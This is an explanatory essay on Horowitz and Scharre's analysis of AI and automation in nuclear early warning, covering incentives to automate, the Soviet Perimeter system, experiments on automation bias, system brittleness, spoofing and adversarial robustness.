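# Horowitz and Scharre on AI, automation and nuclear false alarms

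## The two papers and their account of why states automate nuclear systems

Nuclear-armed states watch for missile attacks with early warning systems, in which satellites, radars, computers and watch officers detect launches and report them to national leaders. Computers have done part of this work since the 1960s, and they also help to transmit launch orders and aim missiles. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have raised the question of how much more of this work states can safely automate. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre addressed this question in two works, which cover why a state might automate, how people and machines might then produce a false alarm, and what agreements might reduce the danger.

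The earlier work, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), is a working paper by Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green on how autonomous systems and AI could affect stability between nuclear powers. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv. Horowitz taught at the University of Pennsylvania, Velez-Green worked as a defence analyst, and Scharre directed the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The paper is not a CNAS report. They discussed a draft at a Stanley Foundation workshop in January 2018 and received part of their funding from the Carnegie Corporation and US military research programmes.

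CNAS published the second work, *AI and International Stability* (2021), which is by Horowitz and Scharre alone. It covers military AI in general, with nuclear operations as one mission among several. Much of it concerns confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, transparency or rules of conduct that states take to make unintended war less likely. Horowitz and Scharre offered these ideas for further study and did not advocate any of them. CNAS (2025) states that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. Horowitz later worked on emerging capabilities in the US Department of Defense, from 2022 to 2024, before returning to the subject as a scholar.

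### Warning errors and kinds of automation

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). In 1983, Soviet satellites produced a false positive when they reported five American missiles that did not exist. For a given set of sensors, lowering the threshold for raising the alarm catches more real attacks but also produces more false positives.

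A government's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, largely determines which error it fears more. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can gain by striking first, and each can wait when a warning looks doubtful.

Unless they specify otherwise, Horowitz and colleagues use "automated" and "autonomous" for rule-based systems, which follow if-then rules that people have written, like the autopilot of an airliner. Nuclear forces have operated such systems for decades. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from patterns in training data. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it slowly. Their historical cases come from the era of rule-based software, while the 2021 report and Horowitz's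 later work deal mainly with machine learning.

### Where automation could affect nuclear stability

Horowitz and colleagues looked at three areas, starting with early warning and nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and communications through which leaders decide on and order nuclear use). Much of this area is already automated. From 1968, an American network transmitted emergency messages to forces in the field. Once a person started it, it could deliver them even if an attack destroyed the command centres. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other, yet each could reportedly restore the wartime targets of its whole arsenal in about ten seconds. That speed probably made leaders more comfortable with the change. But Russian missiles reportedly reverted to targets in the United States if they were launched without a flight plan,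 so an accidental launch could have started a war.

Nuclear delivery systems are the second area, and Russia's Poseidon torpedo is the main example. Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018, describing an unmanned underwater vehicle with a massive nuclear warhead, and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. A Russian source suggested that Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces; the naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this and expects simple, fairly direct routes. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York, so leaders trying to end a war might have no reliable way to recall a nuclear strike already under way. Uncrewed platforms that patrol and return, such as nuclear-armed drones, pose a further danger because nobody on board has physical control of the weapon. Operators could lose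 the vehicle, as the United States lost a stealth drone in Iran in 2011, or an intruder could take it over. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed banning such platforms. The third area is conventional forces. Better surveillance might expose missile launchers and submarines, faster combat might leave leaders too little time to think, and a state losing a conventional war might turn to nuclear weapons sooner. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI will make a disarming strike practical, since the attacker would have to find and hit every launcher and submarine almost at once. They add that a government's mistaken belief that such a strike is practical could still change its behaviour.

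### The second-strike argument

Fear of a disarming strike is central to the two papers' explanation of why states automate nuclear systems. A government that is sure it could retaliate after an attack loses relatively little if its warning system misses the first missiles, so the added risk of an accident may well outweigh the small benefit of extra speed. But a government that expects a first strike to destroy its weapons, or to kill its leaders and cut their communications, could lose its entire deterrent if a warning came late. It therefore has reason to accept a higher risk of false alarms and malfunctions in exchange for speed.

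Horowitz and colleagues write that such a government might automate early warning to react faster, deploy uncrewed platforms that can stay out longer, automate new parts of target selection, or move towards a more automated launch posture. They describe a general tendency and do not expect all of these steps at once.

The argument builds on the older problem that nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on a valid order but must never launch by accident or without authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan judged it effectively impossible to guarantee both. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack gives more weight to being ready to launch.

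Whether a state automates its nuclear systems depends on how vulnerable its government believes it is, and even a government with a large arsenal can feel vulnerable. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated response system, arguing that new weapons were shrinking the time available to answer a first strike. Their proposal follows the logic that Horowitz and colleagues describe. The US government, which has more confidence in its deterrent, did not take it up.

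#### China and false negatives

China is the main contemporary case in the 2019 paper. Citing the analyst Lora Saalman, Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials fear a sudden, hard-to-detect attack on their nuclear forces, because Chinese early warning seems inadequate and American prompt-strike weapons are improving. These officials worry most about missing a real attack, whereas American officials worry first about false alarms. China has invested heavily in AI decision aids, partly to help its troops identify and respond to a disarming attack sooner.

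This fits the argument, but the evidence is thin. It comes largely from one analyst's reading of the Chinese debate in 2018, and a decision aid can speed up identification while people still decide whether to launch. In November 2024 Xi Jinping also agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. China's arsenal is also growing. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), put it at roughly 600 warheads, on course for around 1,500 by 2035. If those forces are also harder to destroy, the second-strike argument implies that China should be less tempted to automate.

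#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union provides the historical case. It reportedly built a semi-automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct its operation mainly from interviews with former Soviet officials:

1. The Soviet command would activate the system in a crisis.
2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
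3. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system would check for communications with the General Staff, the high command of the Soviet military.
4. If no order to halt came within a set period, which accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers would launch communication rockets, which would fly over Soviet territory and transmit launch codes to missile silos.

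Human officers in the bunker would thus have made the final decision, though without the normal layers of command above them. The sequence also needed a nuclear explosion to start it, so a mistaken radar or satellite warning could not have set it off alone.

Accounts of Perimeter disagree. Two former Soviet officials, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, told interviewers that the Soviet Union had investigated and possibly developed a dead hand but had never deployed it. They may have meant only a fully automatic version. Two others, Vitalii Kataev and Varfolomei Korobushin, described an active system but did not make clear how automated it was. Horowitz's publications also differ. The 2021 CNAS report calls both the system's functions and its deployment disputed. In a later summary in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz describes the system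 itself as firing the rockets, while the 2026 article with Schwartz treats deployment as fact. The interviews are good evidence that Soviet planners took the idea seriously, but weaker evidence of how much they delegated to a machine.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system could not deter an American attack. According to former Soviet officers, it was there to influence Soviet leaders. Without Perimeter, leaders who received an ambiguous warning of an American attack would feel pressure to use their missiles before losing them, because if they waited and the warning proved true, they might die before giving an order. With Perimeter switched on, retaliation could follow even after their deaths, so they could wait for proof.

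On this account, Soviet leaders automated because they feared for their ability to retaliate, as the second-strike argument predicts, and automation gave them some protection against acting on a false positive. Horowitz and colleagues see a different danger in Perimeter. Governments differ in the risks they will run to protect their deterrent, and a government that misjudges how much risk its rival will accept may escalate a crisis unintentionally.

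### Automation as a means of coercion

A state could also automate its launch system and announce that it had done so. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws away the steering wheel, so that only the other can swerve. They doubted the tactic would work, because automation is in software and is hard to demonstrate to an adversary.

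Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, later worked with Horowitz to test how the targets of such a threat would respond. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), they gave British respondents a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Everyone first read an ambiguous statement in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat that if NATO did so, Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries. In one version, humans remained in control. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically as soon as early warning detected the NATO action. This version also said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

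Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support crossing it. In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public took part, and about 400 read each explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both explicit threats in random order.

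Explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones among both the public and MPs. In the first study, the share of respondents who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%. The additional effect of automation was less consistent.

| Automated compared with non-automated threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
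|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% under human control and 39.1% under automation, yet automation made them more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that they could more easily justify retreat to voters if the threat was unprecedented.

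Most of the change in MPs' ratings came from making the threat explicit. On a seven-point scale of effectiveness, MPs rated an explicit threat under human control 0.39 points higher than an ambiguous one, and automation added another 0.18. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the shifts of 9 to 13 percentage points across the studies as "meaningful but modest".

The experiments tested how people react under threat, so they do not show whether any leader would build such a system. They also avoid the problem of proof that Horowitz and colleagues raised in 2019, because respondents learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that real confirmation would be extremely difficult and that states would have an incentive to bluff, but they reply that a threat need not be fully believed to have some effect.

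Coercion is a second motive for automation. A state confident in its second-strike capability could still automate to extract concessions. Schwartz and Horowitz advise nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike forces, but they say this would reduce only the incentive to automate for defensive purposes.

### Horowitz's restatement in 2026

Horowitz made the second-strike argument again in spring 2026, writing that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than others, and he links Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers to its perceived conventional inferiority to the United States. He also argues separately that regime type matters, because autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and automation would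 reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order.

Horowitz gives several reasons why even a government that fears decapitation might reject fully automated early warning. Militaries want their systems to work, and they struggle to validate AI to the standard that critical systems require. They are also increasingly aware of the flaws in algorithms. They like full control over their weapons, especially weapons of mass destruction, and political leaders want the freedom to manage escalation in a crisis. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz concludes that a state with this fear might consider full automation in theory but is less likely to adopt it in reality.

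Leaders' desire to keep their freedom to act is difficult to reconcile with using automation to coerce an adversary. An automated threat is forceful because the leader gives up control, which Horowitz expects leaders to avoid. Schwartz and Horowitz offer the partial answer that most leaders would refuse, but one who was losing a war might take the risk. That leader would be acting out of desperation on the battlefield, which can occur even when a state's second-strike forces are secure.

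Horowitz writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of AI's effect on strategic stability, and he leaves the link between second-strike confidence and automation as an empirical question for the coming years. The few known cases do not separate his two explanations, because the Soviet Union was an autocracy that feared decapitation and the United States is a democracy that is confident in its deterrent. A democracy that doubted its deterrent, or an autocracy that trusted its own, would make a better test, but governments rarely disclose how far they have automated their nuclear systems.

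## How operators come to believe a false warning

No matter how much of its early warning a state automates, a person usually still has to decide whether to believe the result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a watch officer overlooks a real attack because the screen shows no warning. They make errors of commission when they act on a wrong prompt, as when the officer reports a false alarm as a real attack.

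The opposite failure is the trust gap, a reluctance to rely on a machine even where it outperforms people. Psychologists call much the same thing algorithm aversion. In experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after either made a mistake. Distrust can also cause a false alarm. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

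### The flight-simulator study

Much of the case for automation bias goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate.

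Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, even though their instruments showed otherwise. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

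On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They must therefore have deferred to it for some reason other than thinking it infallible. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists three possible reasons: people take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task, and treat a computer as an authority. All of these could affect a watch officer who knows that the warning system makes mistakes.

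Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. An aid can thus raise average performance while making people perform worse when it fails. That may be acceptable in many jobs, but in nuclear early warning a single failure could outweigh years of better average performance.

Professional pilots made the same mistake in a related simulation that Aviation Today describes. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the cockpit computer then gave a false fire warning, nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the computer's message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

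### Petrov and the wording of an alarm

In the best-known case in nuclear early warning, the operator did not defer to the warning system. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer responsible for alerting the leadership to an American attack. Petrov later recalled that the satellite warning system, Oko, reported five missiles with its "highest" level of confidence. A siren sounded, and a large red backlit screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike".

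Petrov had "a funny feeling" in his gut and put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned.

Horowitz and colleagues reasonably treat this as a case of resisting automation bias, but the odds Petrov gave show how narrow the escape was. He did not know that the alarm was false, and another officer with the same doubts might have passed it on. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is harder to judge, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide how to respond.

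The satellites had detected flashes of light, but the screen presented an interpretation of those flashes, "launch" and "missile strike", as fact. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a screen reading "flash" would have described more accurately what the system had measured and would have made automation bias less likely. But the officer would then have had to work out what the flash meant, possibly with only minutes to spare.

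This idea is plausible, but the experimental support for it is weak. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose between manoeuvres with the help of an automated adviser that sometimes recommended the worse one. Those who used a more transparent version followed its bad advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what the idea predicts. But the experiment was small and did not test quite the same thing. Participants who used the more transparent version still saw a recommendation, whereas Horowitz and colleagues would remove the conclusion from the screen.

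### The Patriot shootdowns

In the opening stages of the 2003 Iraq War, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. Human operators had the authority to fire in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Governments often respond to worries about automation by promising that a human will make the final decision, a safeguard the Patriot system already had.

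Army investigators found that automation bias was pervasive among Patriot units, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". One Army researcher concluded that the crews had in effect ceded control to the machine. Horowitz and colleagues take this as evidence that keeping a human in the loop is not enough.

Automation bias was only part of the cause. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the established practice was to default to the automated settings. An operator who follows such a practice may be doing what the organisation expects. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who set those procedures. Petrov and the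 Patriot crews both had the final say, and the difference in outcome may be due as much to their organisations as to their temperaments.

### VRYAN and trust built in peacetime

National leaders can also defer to a machine. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It tracked the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States and was meant to notify Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the Americans from gaining decisive superiority.

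VRYAN's weakness was in its data. Soviet leaders already believed that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike, and intelligence officers tended to submit reports that agreed with them. VRYAN processed these reports, so its quantitative analysis reflected the leaders' own fears. Most of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more likely to believe numerical results. Their alarm peaked in 1983, when NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer and the Soviets allegedly raised the readiness of some forces, fearing that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

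Horowitz and colleagues take this account from a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisers. The account shows convincingly how a computer can make a prejudice look like a finding, but it cannot show how much VRYAN added to fears that Soviet leaders held anyway. Horowitz and colleagues call the leaders' attitude a precursor to automation bias, which seems about right, since the leaders treated the computer's output as support for their own judgment without giving that judgment up.

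VRYAN also could not be tested on whether it would recognise a surprise nuclear attack, because nobody has data on what reliably precedes one. Any successor would have the same problem. Leaders can only watch how such a program performs in peacetime, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that good peacetime performance may lull them into trusting it in a crisis. Yet even a system that could not detect an attack at all would correctly report "no attack" every day through thirty years of peace.

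Evidence from other fields supports the psychological half of this argument. A 2016 review of automation bias research, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, its results can't show how much of the deference came from those first ten.

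### Experiments with AI advice

Most military AI decision aids are still in research and development, but armed forces have begun to use some. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to give commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. Research on how soldiers respond to such aids is limited, and Horowitz has contributed to some of it.

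In 2022 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their own answer or switch. The instructions described the algorithm or analyst either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

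Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They found that reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as background increased. The estimated chance that people would switch their answer was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

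The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may appear, because it counts every switch, including those in which a participant sensibly took correct advice. The top end also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured errors only on the easier trials, in which a participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

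| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right (share of trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background, so these do not easily explain the gap. Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while testing made little difference to the public.

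Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups were far more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the trial counts cast doubt on this. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets received AI advice in 44% of 2,360 trials, and half of all trials were easier ones, which implies about 519 easier trials with AI advice. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed is not showing distrust, so the true rate of algorithm aversion is probably lower. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because they count only people who changed their answer.

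It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had chosen to apply to West Point and been admitted, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common. AI background did not predict errors in the adjusted analysis, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protects people from errors, but the analysis tested for a linear relationship and could have missed a nonlinear one.

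Neither experiment reveals much about how a nuclear watch officer would behave. Participants identified aircraft on a screen with nothing at stake, and a random half of the advice they received was wrong. A watch officer may spend years of quiet shifts with a system that is nearly always right, then face one alarm with no picture to check it against. If people defer more to reliable aids, as the 2016 review found, these experiments may understate the danger. They also tested only errors of commission, so they don't show how operators would respond if the system failed to flag a real attack, the error that a government with a vulnerable arsenal fears most.

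### Horowitz's model of trust over time

In 2026 Horowitz proposed that trust in a new technology tends to pass through three periods. In the first, automation bias, people think the technology works better than it does. Disappointment or accidents then lead to a trust gap, in which people rely on the technology too little even as it keeps improving. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With more knowledge and experience, users reach calibration, where their expectations roughly match what the technology can do.

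Horowitz considers the automation bias period the most dangerous for nuclear stability, since militaries may hand early warning tasks to algorithms that are not ready. The trust gap is also risky, because leaders who refuse to use faster processing lose the time it could give them to discover that a warning is false. But Horowitz adds that a small trust gap might be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias.

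The 2026 model is more optimistic than Horowitz's earlier work. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues described people as slow to trust a machine but willing to surrender their judgment once they did. In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn described the trust gap giving way to renewed, more stable overconfidence as the technology matured. In the 2026 model, people instead learn to trust the machine about as much as its reliability warrants. The change affects whether we should expect long experience with a warning system to make its operators safer or more complacent, and the research on reliable aids favours the older view that they become more complacent.

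Calibration also depends on feedback. Pilots and air defence crews can learn from many right and wrong results. Early warning officers can learn how often their system reports an attack that is not happening, but not how it would perform in a real one. Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some technologies never go through a hype cycle. Users of nuclear early warning systems may never reach the model's third period.

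Training is Horowitz's main remedy, and in the 2021 CNAS report he and Scharre called education and training critical to the responsible use of AI in early warning. A mine-detection experiment, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gives this some support. When an automated aid was prone to false alarms, people became more willing to report a mine, but only if they did not know the aid's false alarm rate. Militaries could easily tell watch officers the false alarm rate of their own systems, at least for peacetime.

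The radiologists' errors fell with long experience but remained large, and the reminder about other fire indicators did not stop the pilots. Alberdi et al. argue that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. An operator may skip a cross-check, check but discount the result, or look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Telling people to check more often helps mainly with skipped checks. Patriot operators now train on scenarios like those of 2003, but such training will achieve little if their commanders still expect them to follow the machine by default.

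## How a warning system can err or be deceived

An operator who defers to a warning system causes a false alarm only if the system is wrong. The system can err when it operates in conditions its designers did not prepare it for, or when someone deceives it.

### Brittleness

Automated systems are often brittle, meaning they perform very well under known conditions but fail badly outside them. The cause of this brittleness depends on the kind of software.

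A rule-based system fails in situations its designers did not foresee, because it has no rule for them or applies one that no longer makes sense. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications. NASA achieved it for the space shuttle, but that took teams of engineers, and the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, compared with over 20 million for the F-35 fighter.

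A machine-learning system fails when conditions differ from its training data. A launch detector trained on one type of missile might miss another, or mistake an unfamiliar heat source for a launch. It would usually still give an answer, perhaps with high confidence, so the operator might not notice that anything had changed. The 2021 CNAS report describes such systems as deceptively capable, because they can outperform people in a laboratory and then fail dramatically in the real world.

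People can draw on knowledge from outside the warning system. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, write that Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. A program that only classified flashes of light could not have taken this into account.

### Detecting a launch and predicting an attack

Early warning can involve detecting a launch or predicting an attack. Detection means working out from sensor data whether a missile has left the ground. Prediction means judging from military movements and other intelligence whether an adversary is about to strike. The Soviet program VRYAN was an attempt at prediction.

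Launch detection is the easier task, since a launch gives off heat and light. Even so, Horowitz writes that developers would have to train any launch-detection algorithm on simulated data, because there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks. This claim seems too strong for single launches, since missile tests and space launches provide real examples. It is right about a large attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles, decoys and damaged sensors, because nobody has ever recorded one. A simulation of such an attack contains only what its makers thought to include, so an algorithm trained on it may, like a rule-based system, fail in a case that nobody foresaw.

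Prediction is much harder because, as with VRYAN, nobody has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues add that intelligence services can track a large mobilisation but cannot know what leaders intend, and the leaders may not yet have decided what to do. A government that fears an attack may also ready its missiles so that it can launch them before they are destroyed, and to its rival this may look like preparation for a first strike. Better sensors would show the activity more clearly but would not reveal the reason for it.

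Horowitz and colleagues compare a rule-based predictor to antivirus software, which searches for the known signatures of malicious programs. The analysts who wrote the predictor's rules would not know the signature of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Machine learning doesn't need a known signature, but it could at best flag activity as unusual, and a military exercise is also unusual. Such a tool could help analysts decide where to look, but its output would not be an estimate of the chance of war.

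The wording of a system's output can also turn a detection into a prediction, as it did on the Soviet screen in 1983. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects missiles being fuelled but reports them as "preparing to launch".

### Spoofing, data poisoning and third parties

Spoofing means feeding a working system false or altered inputs so that it misreads them. Data poisoning means corrupting a system's training data, so that it learns the wrong thing before anyone uses it.

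In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues described both as general weaknesses of machine learning and cited them among their reasons for judging it too immature for nuclear operations. They did not develop a scenario in which someone spoofs an early warning system. Their hacking scenarios concern weapons platforms and conventional forces, and some involve catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes escalation between two states.

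Horowitz and colleagues describe a less likely worst case in which a third party takes control of an uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle and uses it to attack another country. The vehicle's owner could cut its communication links to keep intruders out, but would then be unable to recall it, and intruders might still get in by other routes.

The other scenario begins with a limited conventional war between two nuclear-armed states. A third party hacks an autonomous weapon belonging to one of them and turns it on targets that both sides had left alone. The attacked state has little time to find out who was responsible, and the heavy fighting helps the third party stay hidden.

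Horowitz wrote in 2026 that early-warning algorithms might be vulnerable to hacking or spoofing "by adversaries or third parties". He did not explain how this might happen, but the two groups would probably have different aims. An adversary that planned to attack would want the system to miss its missiles. It would have little reason to fake an attack by its own forces, since the victim might retaliate. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have a reason to cause a false alarm.

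The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on nuclear use, partly because adversaries could manipulate its inputs and partly because there is no data on nuclear wars. It argues that the greater danger lies in human miscalculation and in deception aimed at people, noting that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. This is a good argument against expecting an automated launch, but a weaker one against fearing a spoofed warning, which would work by persuading a human leader.

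### Resistance to deception in 2025 and 2026

Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no known solution to spoofing attacks on neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern machine learning. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers alter a picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and check whether the network still names it correctly. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples and a network's resistance to them adversarial robustness.

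Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a decade of research has not brought neural networks close to the robustness of human vision. One standard network in their study classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them correctly under adversarial attack.

Their explanation is geometric. Each small image in their main test has 3,072 numbers, so they treat it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. For a category such as "cat", they sampled the set of all images that the network would label "cat" with more than 90% confidence. Real images in a category varied along only about 10 dimensions, but the network's set extended along about 3,060. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a slight change to an image of a dog can make the network label it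 "cat".

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as this explanation predicts, but this is a correlation and other differences between the networks may also matter. Salvatore and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text. Its sets were about as large for meaningless strings of letters as for real descriptions, which suggests that broader training does not remove the problem.

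Developers can make a network more robust by including adversarial examples in its training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks hardened this way, all published by 2024. In the main test on small images, the most robust one was right 93.6% of the time on ordinary images and 75.28% under attack. The best unhardened network scored 99.5% on ordinary images. Compared with unhardened networks of the same or a similar design, hardened ones lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, depending on the test. A military that hardened a warning algorithm against deception might therefore have to accept more errors in everyday use.

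*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that a network can resist adversarial attacks without categorizing things as people do. An operator therefore could not assume that a system hardened against such attacks would make only mistakes a person would understand.

These results do not measure how easily someone could fool a real warning system. In the standard tests, the attacker can alter the digital image directly and usually knows the model in detail. Someone trying to deceive a missile-warning satellite would have to change what its sensors detect or break into a closed military network, probably without having seen the model. But the results support the 2019 judgment that machine learning has no general defence against deception, and seven years of research have not overturned it.

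### How much an alarm should count

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. The following figures are purely illustrative and do not come from Horowitz or Scharre. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about once every 14 months. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

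(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

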